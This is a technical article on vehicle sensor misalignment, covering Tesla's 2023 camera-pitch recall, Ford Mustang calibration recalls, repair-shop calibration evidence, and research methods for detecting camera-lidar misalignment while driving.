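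Other sensors can supply some of what a sparse lidar misses. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Yang (2026) reduced the nuScenes lidar from 32 beams to 8. The score fell from 0.582 to 0.176 mAP with lidar alone, but only from 0.642 to 0.391 with lidar and cameras. Pseudo-labels from the cameras raised the lidar-only score to just 0.199.

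Unfamiliarity seems to account for a larger share of the performance loss with cameras than with lidar. In CamShift, training on the small car's own images removed most of the loss. A camera mounted lower still records a full image, but a lidar with fewer beams collects no data from the gaps between them.

### How many labels each remedy needs

A carmaker has to choose a remedy while labelled recordings from the new vehicle are scarce. The table shows how much of the original drop in score each remedy recovered. Uecker and Zöllner trained no model on four lidars, so their drop is measured from the score on the original lidar.

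| Remedy | Labelled data from the new vehicle | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Frustum Drop and Mis-Calibration, one lidar to four | None | 90% (simulation) |
| Rist and colleagues' method, between nuScenes and Waymo | None | About 25% |
| Pseudo-labels, RoboTaxi to RoboBus | None, but needs recordings | None |
| Fine-tuning all layers, RoboTaxi to RoboBus | 10% of the dataset, at most about 1,300 frames | 98% |
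| Joint training, then fine-tuning the backbone and neck | The full training set, drawn from about 13,000 frames | All, plus 3.6 points |

Augmentation is the cheapest option and can begin before the new vehicle exists, but its best result is for a new vehicle whose lidar produces more points than the old one's. Fine-tuning on about a thousand labelled frames looks practical before release, especially since the carmaker needs some labelled recordings from the new vehicle anyway to measure the model's accuracy. The frames used to measure accuracy must be separate from those used for training. If the model still misses distant pedestrians after training on the new lidar's own data, the remaining options are a denser lidar, help from other sensors, or a lower speed limit for the function.

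## Tesla's 2023 recall for misaligned cameras

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed the sensors deliberately and usually gave the software the correct new values. Carmakers also sell some cars with sensors at unintended angles. In July 2023, Tesla recalled 1,337 cars because their forward-facing cameras might point too high or too low. It estimated that 80 percent of the cars had the fault.

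Tesla described the recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-489* (2023), a filing published by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The recall covers Model S, Model X and Model Y cars of model year 2023, built between January and July of that year. If the cameras' pitch was outside Tesla's specification, automatic emergency braking, forward collision warning and lane keeping assistance could become unavailable without alerting the driver.

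Tesla began investigating on 23 May, after a rise in the number of customers' cars whose camera pitch was out of specification. On 7 July it confirmed what it called the suspected root cause, which it did not disclose, and decided on a recall. By then, or within the following week, it had received 83 warranty claims and two field reports that might be related. It knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths.

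Tesla identified the cars to recall by combining manufacturing records with pitch angles recorded on board the cars. It offered owners a free inspection and, where necessary, an adjustment. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, gave a repair time of less than twenty minutes. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V-489* (2025), Tesla had inspected or repaired 1,161 of the cars by the end of 2024. *Forward-facing camera misaligned*, a copy of US government data from May 2026, gives a completion rate of 88.7 percent, which leaves about 150 cars unchecked.

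### The angle and the silence

The cameras in these cars pointed at the wrong angle and, separately, the driver got no warning when the safety functions stopped working. With a warning, a misaligned camera is mostly an inconvenience, because the driver knows to brake without help and can book a repair. Tesla described the risk in terms of the missing warning, saying that drivers might rely on features that were unavailable.

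Tesla had already addressed badly angled cameras in a 2018 service bulletin, *Adjust Camera Pitch, 2nd Generation Autopilot*. It covers Model S and Model X cars built between October 2016 and March 2017, and classes their out-of-specification pitch as "non-safety-related". The bulletin mentions no loss of functions. This fits the idea that a silent loss of functions made the 2023 fault a safety defect, although Tesla didn't explain either classification.

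The 2023 remedy dealt only with the cameras' angle. Tesla adjusted the cameras, narrowed the range of angles it allowed at the factory, and added a check before delivery for cars whose camera angle it had not yet confirmed. The filing lists no software change that would warn a driver if a camera later moved out of range.

### Had the software detected the angle?

The cars had measured the misalignment, since Tesla used their pitch data to define the recall. Tesla may also have received that data before the complaints, because its investigation started 16 days before the first warranty claim it counted. But the gap may have another explanation. The first claim was on 8 June, the day Tesla added limits for its newest camera hardware to its workshop procedure, and technicians may have had trouble recognising the fault before then.

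The recall documents do not establish whether the software switched the functions off because the camera's measured angle exceeded a limit, or whether they dropped out for some other reason. Tesla entered "N/A" in the field for any warning that could occur.

Copies of Tesla's internal alerts, hosted by the owners' app Tessie, show that Tesla's software can make such a comparison. One alert, *APP_w142_fwdCamPitchProblem*, appears when the camera's pitch is too far off for the computer to compensate by "dynamic cropping", which presumably means shifting the part of the image it uses. The driver sees a message that Autopilot and active safety features are unavailable and that the camera needs alignment. In the forum thread *Autopilot / Active Safety features unavailable. Camera alignment required*, the owner of a 2023 Model Y describes getting this message three times in a month.

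If that alert had worked in all the recalled cars, drivers would have been warned of the loss. Tesla may have added the alert or its message later, or the alert may not have triggered at the angles concerned. Neither page is dated, so they don't show which explanation is right.

A second alert is more closely related to the fault in the recall. According to Tessie's *APP_w145_camSelfCalIssue*, it responds to sudden jumps in a camera's measured angles, which may mean the camera is badly mounted. Autopilot features may then be unavailable or work incorrectly, but in at least one version of Tesla's software, the driver gets no message.

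Unfinished calibration is another possible explanation. According to Tesla's *Calibrating Cameras*, from the current Model X manual, automatic emergency braking is unavailable until the cameras have calibrated themselves on the road. The car shows a progress indicator, and a message appears if the driver tries to use a feature that isn't ready. But drivers don't switch on emergency braking each time they need it, so someone who never uses cruise control might never trigger the message. Even the current alert for uncalibrated cameras, described in Tesla's *Troubleshooting Alerts*, lists only cruise control and Autosteer, the lane-centring function, as unavailable. This would explain the lack of a warning, but it is a conjecture based on later manuals.

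If a car had measured its camera's true pitch and stored it, its calibration file was correct, and the problem was that the camera's view fell outside the range the software could handle. "Misaligned" in the recall means that the camera's angle differed from Tesla's specification, but the angle may still have matched the stored value. The remedy would still be mechanical, because neither retraining the model nor remeasuring the angle would bring the camera back within range.

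### What half a degree does to a distance

A wrong camera angle causes a different kind of harm if the functions stay on and the calibration file has the wrong pitch, because the software still outputs distances but they are wrong.

If a camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road, the point where a car 50 metres ahead touches the road is arctan(1.4 ÷ 50) = 1.6 degrees below the horizon. If the camera has tilted down by 0.5 degrees and the software doesn't correct for it, that point appears only 1.1 degrees below the assumed horizon, and the calculated distance is 1.4 ÷ tan(1.1°), or about 73 metres. If the camera has tilted up by the same amount, the angle appears to be 2.1 degrees and the calculated distance is about 38 metres.

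| True distance | Angle below horizon | Distance if camera tilts down 0.5° | Distance if camera tilts up 0.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 4.0° | 23 m | 18 m |
| 50 m | 1.6° | 73 m | 38 m |
| 100 m | 0.8° | 266 m | 62 m |

For small errors, the mistake in the estimated distance grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a test in a car park could easily miss it. With the camera tilted down, anything more than 160 metres away appears at or above the expected horizon, so the formula gives no usable distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this tilt shifts the image by only about nine rows.

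A camera tilted down is more dangerous than one tilted up. A function designed to brake when a stopped car is 50 metres ahead would not brake until the car was actually 38 metres away. At 100 km/h, stopping within 50 metres takes a deceleration of 7.7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Stopping within 38 metres takes 10.1 m/s², more than most road tyres can deliver.

These figures illustrate the geometry and don't predict what a Tesla would do. A learned model can also use other cues, such as a car's apparent size, which half a degree of tilt barely changes, or the car's motion between frames. These cues can reduce the error, but a network may not use them, as van Dijk and de Croon's results show.

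### Setting the angle in factories and workshops

Technicians calibrate a camera in two main ways. In static calibration the car stands still in front of a target whose position they know, and in dynamic calibration someone drives the car while its software works out the angle from the road. Tesla's workshops use both. Tesla's *Camera - Forward Facing (Pitch Verification)*, in the version from August 2023, sets out the check roughly as follows:

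1. Park on a flat surface, set the suspension to its "Medium" height and turn on Jack Mode, which stops the suspension from levelling itself.
2. Stand a target as close as possible to the front of the car, centred and level, and stick a strip of tape on it with its top edge 149 cm above the ground.
3. Clear the stored calibration and reset the driver-assistance computer.
4. Look at the camera's image on the touchscreen. The top of the tape should lie on a blue line, but anywhere between two green limit lines is acceptable.
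5. If it lies outside them, remove the mirror and the camera cover and turn an adjusting wrench. One full turn tilts the camera by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees.
6. Have the customer drive the car manually until self-calibration is complete, which can take up to 100 miles (160 km).

If the target is two metres from the camera, placing the tape one centimetre too high or too low shifts the reading by about 0.3 degrees. Tesla tells technicians to measure the tape height every time rather than rely on marks left from an earlier car. It also warns that non-standard suspension may require a different tape height.

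Tesla's procedure for older Model S cars allows the tape to lie anywhere between the lines for plus 1 and minus 3 degrees. This four-degree range is surprisingly wide compared with the table above, where half a degree is enough to turn 50 metres into 73. It is probably this wide because the mechanical adjustment only has to bring the camera within the range the software can correct. The software then measures the remaining angle during the drive and corrects for it. A camera that passes the tape test can still produce wrong distances if the drive goes badly or the car stores a wrong result.

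Tesla's Autopilot computer stores the calibrated positions and angles of the cameras, according to an in-car notice quoted by Not a Tesla App, a site for Tesla owners. Tesla's manual requires anyone who replaces the windscreen or a camera to clear these values so that the car calibrates again. If the fitter forgets, the old angles stay in the file and the change goes undetected, at least until the car's own checks on the road pick up the difference.

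Wang, Zhang and Wu (2026) point out in *Assessing Technician Capacity for ADAS Services in the Collision Repair Industry* that repairs to bumpers, mirrors or the body structure, as well as windscreens, can move a sensor's mounting, even when the sensor looks undamaged. Static calibration can fail because of poor lighting, floors that aren't level or a lack of space, according to an equipment maker's white paper reported by Collision Repair Mag.

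### Two batches of Mustangs

Ford has recalled Mustangs twice, each time because workers had set up the factory's calibration equipment incorrectly during a tooling changeover. Ford's filings are NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20V-306* (2020) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-334* (2022).

| | Ford, 2020 | Ford, 2022 | Tesla, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars recalled | 24 | 32 | 1,337 |
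| Share thought to have the fault | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Built | 10–11 February 2020 | 2–18 February 2022 | 17 January–13 July 2023 |
| Cause | Calibration tooling set up wrongly | Calibration tooling set up wrongly | Not disclosed |
| First sign | Trouble codes on some cars at the plant | Audit of alignment data | More customers' cars out of specification |
| Effect on functions | Degraded | Degraded or disabled | Unavailable |
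| Warning to the driver | None | Possible, if a function is disabled | None |

A trouble code is a fault record that a car's computer stores for technicians. In 2020, some of the Mustangs had one for a missing calibration, which led the plant to the problem. The code evidently did not appear on every car. The others had presumably completed their calibration against wrongly placed equipment and stored the result as if it were correct, so there was no missing value to trigger the code.

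The 2020 Mustangs are therefore a better match for the half-degree example than the Teslas are. Their emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping could all keep running in a degraded form. Ford told owners in its *Important Safety Recall Reminder* (2020) that the fault might also block the messages warning that these features weren't working properly. Ford did not publish the size of the misalignment in either case, so the loss of braking performance is unknown. Ford knew of no accidents.

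Ford found the second batch through a routine audit of alignment data, which was an improvement because an audit doesn't depend on the affected car detecting its own fault. The audit still came too late to avoid a recall of 32 cars. Ford recalled far fewer cars than Tesla, probably because a tooling error affects every car built until someone corrects it, and the 2020 error lasted only two days. In both Ford recalls, dealers repeated the alignment procedure.

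### How often repairs leave a sensor misaligned

Repair shops handle far more cars than these recalls did, in less controlled conditions than a factory's. The best direct evidence of how their repairs turn out is *Consumer experiences with crash avoidance feature repairs* (2024), a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The IIHS asked nearly 500 owners about repairs to front crash prevention, blind spot detection or driver-assistance cameras. According to CarPro's *Crash avoidance systems improve safety but complicate repairs, study finds*, about two-thirds of those whose repair involved a new windscreen had problems with the technology afterwards. The figure was nearly three-quarters after crash damage and less than half after other repairs.

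These high rates measure problems that owners noticed, not misalignment itself, and could include warning lights with some other cause. Owners would not have noticed a camera that was half a degree off and triggered no alert. Problems were also more likely when the shop had performed a calibration, but this may only be because difficult repairs are the ones that need it. According to Autobody News' *IIHS Research Scientist*, an interview with the survey's designer, Alexandra Mueller, the sample can't show how widespread the problem is among all cars on the road.

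Industry figures suggest that some shops may be skipping calibrations. *The current state of calibrations*, by the insurance-claims software company CCC, reports that more than 23 percent of US appraisals for repairable cars in 2025 included a calibration, up from 0.9 percent in 2017. The repair chain Caliber had projected that up to 60 percent of collision repairs would require one in 2025, according to its *Calibration update*. The difference between the two figures can't show how common skipping is, because Caliber's is the upper end of a forecast by a company with a commercial interest in calibration, and the two may not count the same repairs.

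The *UK ADAS Calibration Report 2026*, from the calibration firm ADAS Line, found that 16 percent of 556 enquiries to the firm followed a windscreen replacement where the provider could not complete the calibration. This confirms that such cases happen but doesn't show how often they do, because people whose calibration went well have no reason to contact the firm.

The September 2026 study by Wang, Zhang and Wu surveyed 304 US collision repair businesses by telephone about their capacity to calibrate driver-assistance systems. Only 72 had a technician with any training in these systems, and 42 of those had someone with formal training from a carmaker. About 65 percent sent calibration out to other firms, while 12.5 percent did it themselves. The mix of business types matched the industry's, which supports the results, although the 304 came from a list of 5,000 and willing respondents may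 differ from the rest. Specialists may well produce better calibrations, but the survey didn't measure calibration quality or other outcomes.

Estimating the misalignment rate would require measuring the sensors on a random sample of repaired cars, and none of this evidence comes from such measurements. One weak point is that 77 percent of the surveyed shops do their own diagnostic scans, though few calibrate sensors themselves, and a scan finds only faults that the car has recorded. A scan would have found no fault on a Mustang that had stored the wrong angle without a trouble code.

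## Checking sensor alignment while driving

Even after a workshop sets a sensor at the right angle, vibration and heat can make it drift, as Possenti, Cianca and colleagues point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A car with both a camera and a lidar can check for drift while driving, because the two sensors record the same scene. Software uses the stored extrinsic parameters to project the lidar points into the camera image. If one sensor has turned, those parameters are no longer right, and points that struck a parked van land beside the van in the image instead of on it.

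### What a small misalignment costs

Errors in a sensor's angle are usually a bigger problem than errors in its position. According to *Improvement on LiDAR-Camera Calibration Using Square Targets* (2025), sensors typically sit within millimetres of their intended position, but their angles are often wrong by one degree or even a few. Such an error is an unknown change until calibration records it.

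Two papers measured the harm on nuScenes, using detectors that combine camera and lidar data. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a detector's scores with and without a module that learns to line up the two sets of features. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) tested BEVFusion at three levels of misalignment from a standard benchmark, which they describe only as mild, medium and severe. The scores below are nuScenes detection scores in percent.

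| Detector | Error | Aligned | Misaligned | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaFusion, no alignment module | 0.5° and 5 cm | 73.2 | 70.8 | 3% |
| MambaFusion, no alignment module | 1° and 10 cm | 73.2 | 67.9 | 7% |
| MambaFusion, with module | 0.5° and 5 cm | 74.8 | 73.4 | 2% |
| MambaFusion, with module | 1° and 10 cm | 74.8 | 71.6 | 4% |
| BEVFusion | Mild | 70.3 | 58.4 | 17% |
| BEVFusion | Medium | 70.3 | 49.4 | 30% |
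| BEVFusion | Severe | 70.3 | 42.4 | 40% |

A misaligned pair of sensors can be worse than a single sensor. BEVFusion scored higher without camera data (53.6 percent) than with both sensors at medium misalignment. Essl and colleagues also trained a version to work with either sensor alone. That version scored 69.6 percent without the camera, but 59.2 percent with both sensors at mild misalignment. Switching off the camera would therefore have helped, if the lidar was still in the right place.

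The harm depends heavily on which sensor has moved. Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026), in *FlowCalib*, turned the lidar by 3 degrees in one test and the camera by 3 degrees the other way in another, so the mismatch between the sensors was the same in both. Four fusion detectors lost a lot of accuracy when the lidar was turned and very little when the camera was. These detectors rely mainly on the lidar to place objects, and a 3-degree turn shifts an object 50 metres away by 2.6 metres to one side. MambaFusion's tests moved only the camera, which may help to explain why it lost so much less accuracy than BEVFusion. The benchmark's angles may also have been larger.

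Benchmarks from 2023 already included alignment errors among dozens of other faults. The newer results add a reason to check for misalignment separately. A detector with an alignment module like MambaFusion's keeps working when a camera is displaced, so its output shows little sign of the problem. Possenti and colleagues likewise say that fusion in general can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it.

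### Asking only whether the sensors are aligned

To correct a misalignment, software could estimate the right values and write them into the calibration file. Neural networks can estimate these values fairly well on data similar to their training data. The network in *Native-Domain Cross-Attention for Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Calibration Under Large Initial Perturbations* (2026) started from errors of up to 10 degrees and 50 centimetres. It met the looser of two accuracy criteria in 88 percent of cases and the stricter one in 41 percent.

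Automatic correction can also make the alignment worse. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (Ma and Yan, November 2026) tested a simple method with no learned parts. The method finds places where the lidar distance jumps, such as the outline of a car, and adjusts the alignment until these points fall on edges in the image. Over 27 recorded drives, it increased the average rotation error from 1.25 to 6.24 degrees. When it started from the correct values, it moved away from them.

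Outdoor images contain many edges unrelated to distance, such as those of leaves, road texture and shadows. In a sample of cases with small errors, the true alignment scored better on the method's measure of fit than the wrong starting values 77 percent of the time. Yet in 93 percent of cases, the search ended at a wrong alignment that scored better than the true one. The measure was therefore reasonably good for detecting that the starting values were wrong, but poor for finding the correct ones.

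For large errors, using 20 frames at once reduced the rotation error by 2.5 degrees but increased the position error by 18 centimetres. Ma and Yan then added a rule that a correction would be accepted only if repeated attempts agreed, and no correction met that condition in the final test.

*Cal or No Cal?*, published in April 2025, avoids the search altogether. Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025), in *Cal or No Cal?*, trained a network to answer one question, whether the camera and lidar are aligned. They give several reasons for not estimating the correction:

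- A correction requires at least 12 numbers for each pair of sensors, the entries of a rotation matrix and a shift. This takes more computing power and is harder to verify.
- Many correction methods need distinctive shapes in the scene or particular driving manoeuvres, so they can't check the alignment at any moment.
- If the camera's focal length is wrong, a method that adjusts only the extrinsic parameters may compensate by giving the sensors a false pose.

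In 2013, Levinson and Thrun had already treated detecting misalignment as a separate task from correcting it. They tested whether small changes to the stored alignment would improve the fit between image edges and jumps in measured distance. The newer network learns which features to compare instead of using these predefined ones.

### How the network compares an image with a lidar scan

The method, which uses a technique called contrastive learning, works as follows:

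1. The software projects the lidar points into the image using the stored calibration. The result is a second image, mostly empty, that contains distances instead of colours.
2. One small network turns the photograph into a grid of features, and another does the same for the distance image.
3. During training, the software shows the networks correctly aligned pairs and pairs that it has misaligned on purpose. The networks learn to produce similar features for the first kind and different features for the second.
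4. The software then freezes both networks and trains a classifier on their combined features. The classifier outputs the probability that the sensors are misaligned.

In step 3, training minimises the average of this quantity over all positions in the grid:

(1 − y) · D² + y · max(0, m − D)²

D is the distance between the photograph's features and the lidar's features at one position. The label y is 0 for an aligned pair and 1 for a misaligned one. Tahiraj and colleagues set the margin, m, to 4. If D is 1, an aligned pair adds 1 to the total, while a misaligned pair adds (4 − 1)² = 9. Training therefore pushes a misaligned pair's features apart until D reaches 4, after which the pair adds nothing.

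This method keeps the grid when comparing images, whereas many contrastive methods first compress each image into a single list of numbers. It keeps the grid because small alignment errors show up as small shifts, such as the nine-pixel shift from a half-degree error in the Tesla example. It uses only the early layers of ResNet-18, a standard image network. This version detected 98 percent of rotations between 0.5 and 1 degree, compared with 89 percent for the full network, which shrinks the image much further.

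### Detection rates, false alarms and speed

The team trained the system on about 39,000 frames of the KITTI dataset and tested it on another 4,541. The table shows the share of misaligned samples that the system detected.

| Error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Rotation of 0.5–1° | 98.0% |
| Rotation of 1–5° | 99.98% |
| Shift of 4–10 cm | 98.4% |
| Shift of 10–20 cm | 99.9% |
| Both, 0.5–5° and 4–10 cm | 98.8% |
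| Both, 5–10° and 10–20 cm (larger than in training) | 99.9% |

The method's false alarm rate was zero to two decimal places. The best earlier method detected slightly more of the small rotations, but its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the aligned samples as misaligned.

The absence of false alarms in the test is limited evidence that they are rare. The aligned test samples were off by no more than 0.1 degrees and half a centimetre, so the test left out cars whose alignment is slightly imperfect but still acceptable. If the system wrongly flagged one frame in 1,500, a test on 4,541 independent frames would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing no false alarms. Consecutive frames look alike, which weakens the evidence further. At ten frames per second, one error in 1,500 frames would produce 24 false alarms an hour, so a car would need to register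 repeated alarms before reacting.

Each check took 26.5 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, compared with 97 and 161 milliseconds for two rival methods. A lidar that scans ten times a second leaves 100 milliseconds per scan, so the check is fast enough on that chip. A car's computer is usually slower and also has to run the perception software.

The system also detected many errors in the camera's intrinsic parameters, although it was not trained on any. It detected 88 percent of errors of 3 to 10 percent, and 93 percent of errors of 10 to 20 percent. Because the check only gives a yes-or-no answer, it can flag a fault that correcting the sensors' pose would only hide.

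### Which sensor has moved?

If a camera has turned one degree to the left, the lidar points appear shifted in its image in almost the same way as if the lidar had turned one degree to the right. A check that compares only these two sensors can't show which one has turned.

Tahiraj and colleagues explain in *FlowCalib* that methods for correcting misalignment between a camera and a lidar learn to move the lidar points until they fit the image. If the camera has been knocked out of position, this makes the two sensors agree by shifting the lidar points away from their correct positions. The car then misplaces everything the lidar detects.

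More sensors can help isolate the fault. Zhang (2022), in *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared sensors in groups of three. Two cameras with overlapping views can estimate distance together, as a pair of eyes does, and the software compares their estimate with the lidar's. Three cameras and a lidar form three such groups, and the pattern of mismatches depends on which single sensor is faulty.

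| Faulty sensor | Cameras 1 and 2, lidar | Cameras 1 and 3, lidar | Cameras 2 and 3, lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 | Mismatch | Mismatch | Match |
| Camera 2 | Mismatch | Match | Mismatch |
| Camera 3 | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Lidar | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |

Two faulty cameras would cause a mismatch in all three groups, exactly as a faulty lidar would. With one lidar and n cameras, the method can identify up to n − 2 faulty sensors.

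Zhang designed the method to catch attackers who shine light into the sensors, which distorts the data far more than turning a sensor by half a degree does. The method also needs several cameras that see the same objects. Neighbouring cameras on the nuScenes cars share only a narrow strip of the scene, so three cameras rarely see the same object.

Radar can also serve as a reference for checking the other sensors. Possenti and colleagues describe a system that diagnoses camera and lidar faults by assuming the radar has none, although a radar can be misaligned too. Radar is also poorly suited to detecting vertical errors because it lacks reliable height measurements. *RC-AutoCalib* (Luu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a method that estimates the correction between radar and camera, works around this by adding a view from above, where height matters less.

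### Testing the lidar against the vehicle's motion

Another approach is to compare the lidar data with the car's movement. In the earlier case, the lidar has turned 1 degree in yaw (left or right), but the calibration file has not been updated. A signpost 50 metres straight ahead appears 50 × sin 1° = 0.87 metres to one side. In the earlier lane example, a car in the middle of the neighbouring lane had 0.85 metres to spare, so this error is just enough to make it appear over the line.

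One scan can't reveal the error, because a signpost really could stand 0.87 metres to one side. But after the car has driven 10 metres straight towards the post, the measured offset has shrunk to 40 × sin 1° = 0.70 metres, so the post seems to have drifted 17 centimetres sideways. A correctly aligned lidar would show no sideways drift, because the post is fixed. All other fixed objects show the same drift, which equals the distance driven times the sine of the yaw error.

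FlowCalib, published in January 2026, looks for this pattern:

1. Remove the points that lie on the road, because a flat surface has few features to track.
2. Convert the remaining points to the car's coordinates with the stored rotation.
3. Remove moving objects, which have motion of their own.
4. Estimate the scene flow, an arrow for each point that shows where it went between two scans.
5. Feed the arrows, together with statistics about their lengths and directions, to a network. One output gives the probability of any misalignment, and three others cover roll (a sideways lean), pitch (a tilt up or down) and yaw.

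For the third step, the team used the dataset's hand-made labels to find the moving objects. A car on the road has no such labels, so it would have to rely on its own detector, which the misaligned lidar may already have made less accurate. The method would therefore probably do somewhat worse in practice.

The team tested it on nuScenes data with rotations of up to 5 degrees.

| Actual state of the lidar | Share flagged as misaligned |
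|---|---|
| Aligned to within 0.4° | 26% (187 of 714) |
| Error of 0.5–1° | 80% |
| Error of 1–2° | 80% |
| Error of 2–5° | 90% |
| Roll error only | 93% |
| Pitch error only | 25% |
| Yaw error only | 96% |
| Error in all three | 95% |

These results are much weaker than those of *Cal or No Cal?*, but the task is harder and nuScenes has a sparser lidar than KITTI. The high rate of false alarms is the main obstacle to using the method in a car. Combining many scans might reduce that rate if the mistakes in different scans are independent, which the team did not test.

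FlowCalib flagged 25 percent of the scans with only a pitch error and 26 percent of the scans with no error, so its alarm does not help detect a pitch error that occurs alone. At a distance of 50 metres, a pitch error of 1 degree shifts the measured road surface up or down by 0.87 metres, which could make the road look like an obstacle or a real obstacle seem to be underground.

Tahiraj and colleagues suggest that pitch is hard to detect because it moves all points up or down uniformly, whereas the effect of yaw varies with a point's position. This can't be the whole explanation, because on a straight road a yaw error also turns all the arrows by the same angle, yet FlowCalib detects yaw well. The wide vertical gaps between the laser beams may matter more, because they make small vertical movements hard to measure.

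FlowCalib's good result for roll is also puzzling, because tilting the lidar sideways doesn't change the arrow of an object that comes straight towards the car. FlowCalib must be detecting roll from bends in the road or from the point positions that some of its statistics include.

Other methods estimate roll and pitch from the road surface, which should look level to a correctly aligned lidar. This check could cover the gap, at least when the car isn't leaning or braking.

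A car could also run FlowCalib alongside a comparison of camera and lidar. If the comparison shows a misalignment but FlowCalib finds none in the lidar, the camera has probably moved. At present error rates, however, FlowCalib would flag the lidar about a quarter of the time when only the camera had moved, and the car would identify the wrong sensor as misaligned.

### When the sensors agree but are wrong

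A camera and a lidar on the same roof rack can turn together. Comparing the two then reveals no mismatch, even though the car misplaces every object around it. FlowCalib can in principle catch this if the turn is in yaw.

Calibration can also make the camera and lidar agree by hiding an error inside the lidar. *Agreement Is Not Accuracy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) traced one such error to the lidar's elevation angles. Each beam of a spinning lidar sweeps out a cone. If the beam's stored vertical angle is slightly off, the true cone is wider or narrower than the one the software uses. A camera sees only part of the cone, and in that part a wider cone looks much like the cone from a lidar that is tilted or in a different position. Calibration finds the pose that makes the points fit the image, so it compensates for the wrong angles with a wrong pose.

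Adding cameras doesn't necessarily expose the error. Let T₁ and T₂ be the true transformations from the lidar to two cameras, and suppose the lidar's fault adds the same error E to both. Calibration then finds T₁E and T₂E. A common check combines these two results to work out where one camera sits relative to the other, and compares the answer with a measurement made from images alone. The calculation is

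(T₂E)(T₁E)⁻¹ = T₂ E E⁻¹ T₁⁻¹ = T₂T₁⁻¹

The error E cancels, so the check gives the same result as it would with a perfect lidar. The check can detect errors that differ between the two cameras, but not an error they share.

To see the hidden part, the team needed a reference that didn't depend on either sensor. They built six identical metal frames, machined to within about 0.1 millimetres, so the drawings gave the true position of each lidar relative to its camera. They moved a checkerboard in front of the sensors in 13 recording sessions and estimated a correction to each lidar's elevation angles. They tested each correction on sessions they had not used to estimate it, and later on walls and floors whose angles they had measured separately.

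| Measure | Factory angles | Corrected angles |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the lidar's known position | 7.57 mm | 3.04 mm |
| Error in the angle between two surfaces | 0.453° | 0.343° |
| Mismatch in the check between cameras | 1.10 mm | 1.10 mm |

The first two measures improved clearly, but the check between cameras did not detect the change. The projected points moved by only about one pixel in the image, so a comparison of camera and lidar would hardly have detected it either.

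Swapping two lidars between frames confirmed that the error came from the lidars rather than the frames or cameras. After the swap, the estimated position of one lidar was 8.70 millimetres from its known position without a correction, 2.14 millimetres with its own correction, and 9.48 millimetres with the correction for the lidar previously on that frame.

A few millimetres of position error are harmless on a road. Angular errors could matter more because their effect grows with distance. The six lidars needed average corrections of up to 0.36 degrees, or about 0.3 metres in height at 50 metres. A single lidar of another model needed 1.1 to 1.7 degrees, or roughly 0.9 to 1.5 metres at the same distance. Lee and colleagues worked over much shorter distances, so these height errors are extrapolations. Because the error is vertical, it could make a low obstacle hard to separate from the road,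 but it wouldn't make a car appear in the wrong lane.

### A checker that has learned only one car

Networks that check or correct alignment depend on their training data, just as detectors do. *SynCalib* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) showed that correction networks can learn a shortcut that works on one sensor setup and fails on others.

The usual training method uses a public dataset in which the true alignment of camera and lidar barely varies. The software adds a random error to that alignment, projects the lidar points into the image and trains the network to predict the error. The correct projection therefore always has nearly the same layout. If the lowest line of lidar points normally crosses the image at row 350 and now crosses it at row 370, the network can calculate the error from that shift without using the photograph. On a car with its lidar mounted elsewhere, row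 370 may be the correct place, and the network will change a calibration that was already right.

To remove the shortcut, Zhu and colleagues generated 32,000 training pairs, each with a different true alignment. They started from simulated 360-degree images that come with exact distances. From each pair of nearby images, they cut out an ordinary camera view and a lidar scan with any relative pose they chose.

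They then trained CMRNext, an existing correction network, on both kinds of data. The starting errors ranged up to 10 degrees for each angle and 20 centimetres along each axis. The table shows the average rotation and position errors that remained after correction, for one dense and one sparser type of lidar.

| Lidar and training data | Tested on fixed setup | Tested on varied setups |
|---|---|---|
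| Livox Mid-360, fixed setup | 0.35° / 1.5 cm | 4.25° / 18.8 cm |
| Livox Mid-360, varied setups | 1.31° / 6.4 cm | 0.72° / 3.1 cm |
| RS-LiDAR-32, fixed setup | 0.63° / 2.3 cm | 6.50° / 21.7 cm |
| RS-LiDAR-32, varied setups | 2.75° / 15.1 cm | 0.99° / 5.2 cm |

When the network was trained on a fixed setup, its position errors on unfamiliar setups were 19 and 22 centimetres. If the starting errors ranged up to 20 centimetres in either direction, they averaged about 19 centimetres, so the network had not improved the position. Its results on the setup it was trained on looked excellent. It also learned faster, which Zhu and colleagues take as another sign of the shortcut.

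Training on varied data made the network far more reliable on new setups. However, it did worse on the fixed setup than the network trained only on that setup, especially with the sparser lidar. A second network, CalibNet, performed poorly whichever data it was trained on, so varied data alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

The team also tested CMRNext on real sensors that they had physically moved. With the sparser lidar, varied training reduced the average rotation error from 5.0 to 1.5 degrees in one position and from 3.2 to 1.7 degrees in another. With the denser lidar, it roughly halved the error to between 0.5 and 0.6 degrees. The remaining position errors were 12 to 15 centimetres, which is above the levels that *Cal or No Cal?* treats as misaligned, so a car that accepted these corrections could trigger the alarm again.

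*Cal or No Cal?* may have the same weakness, although nobody seems to have tested it. Tahiraj and colleagues created their misaligned samples by altering the projection in KITTI, where the true alignment varies only slightly between recordings. For misaligned pairs, their training formula rewards any difference between the two sets of features. The lidar network could produce that difference by recognising an unusual layout of points. Pairing each lidar scan with a photograph of a different street would be a simple test. If the system still separated shifted scans from unshifted ones, it would not be comparing the sensors.

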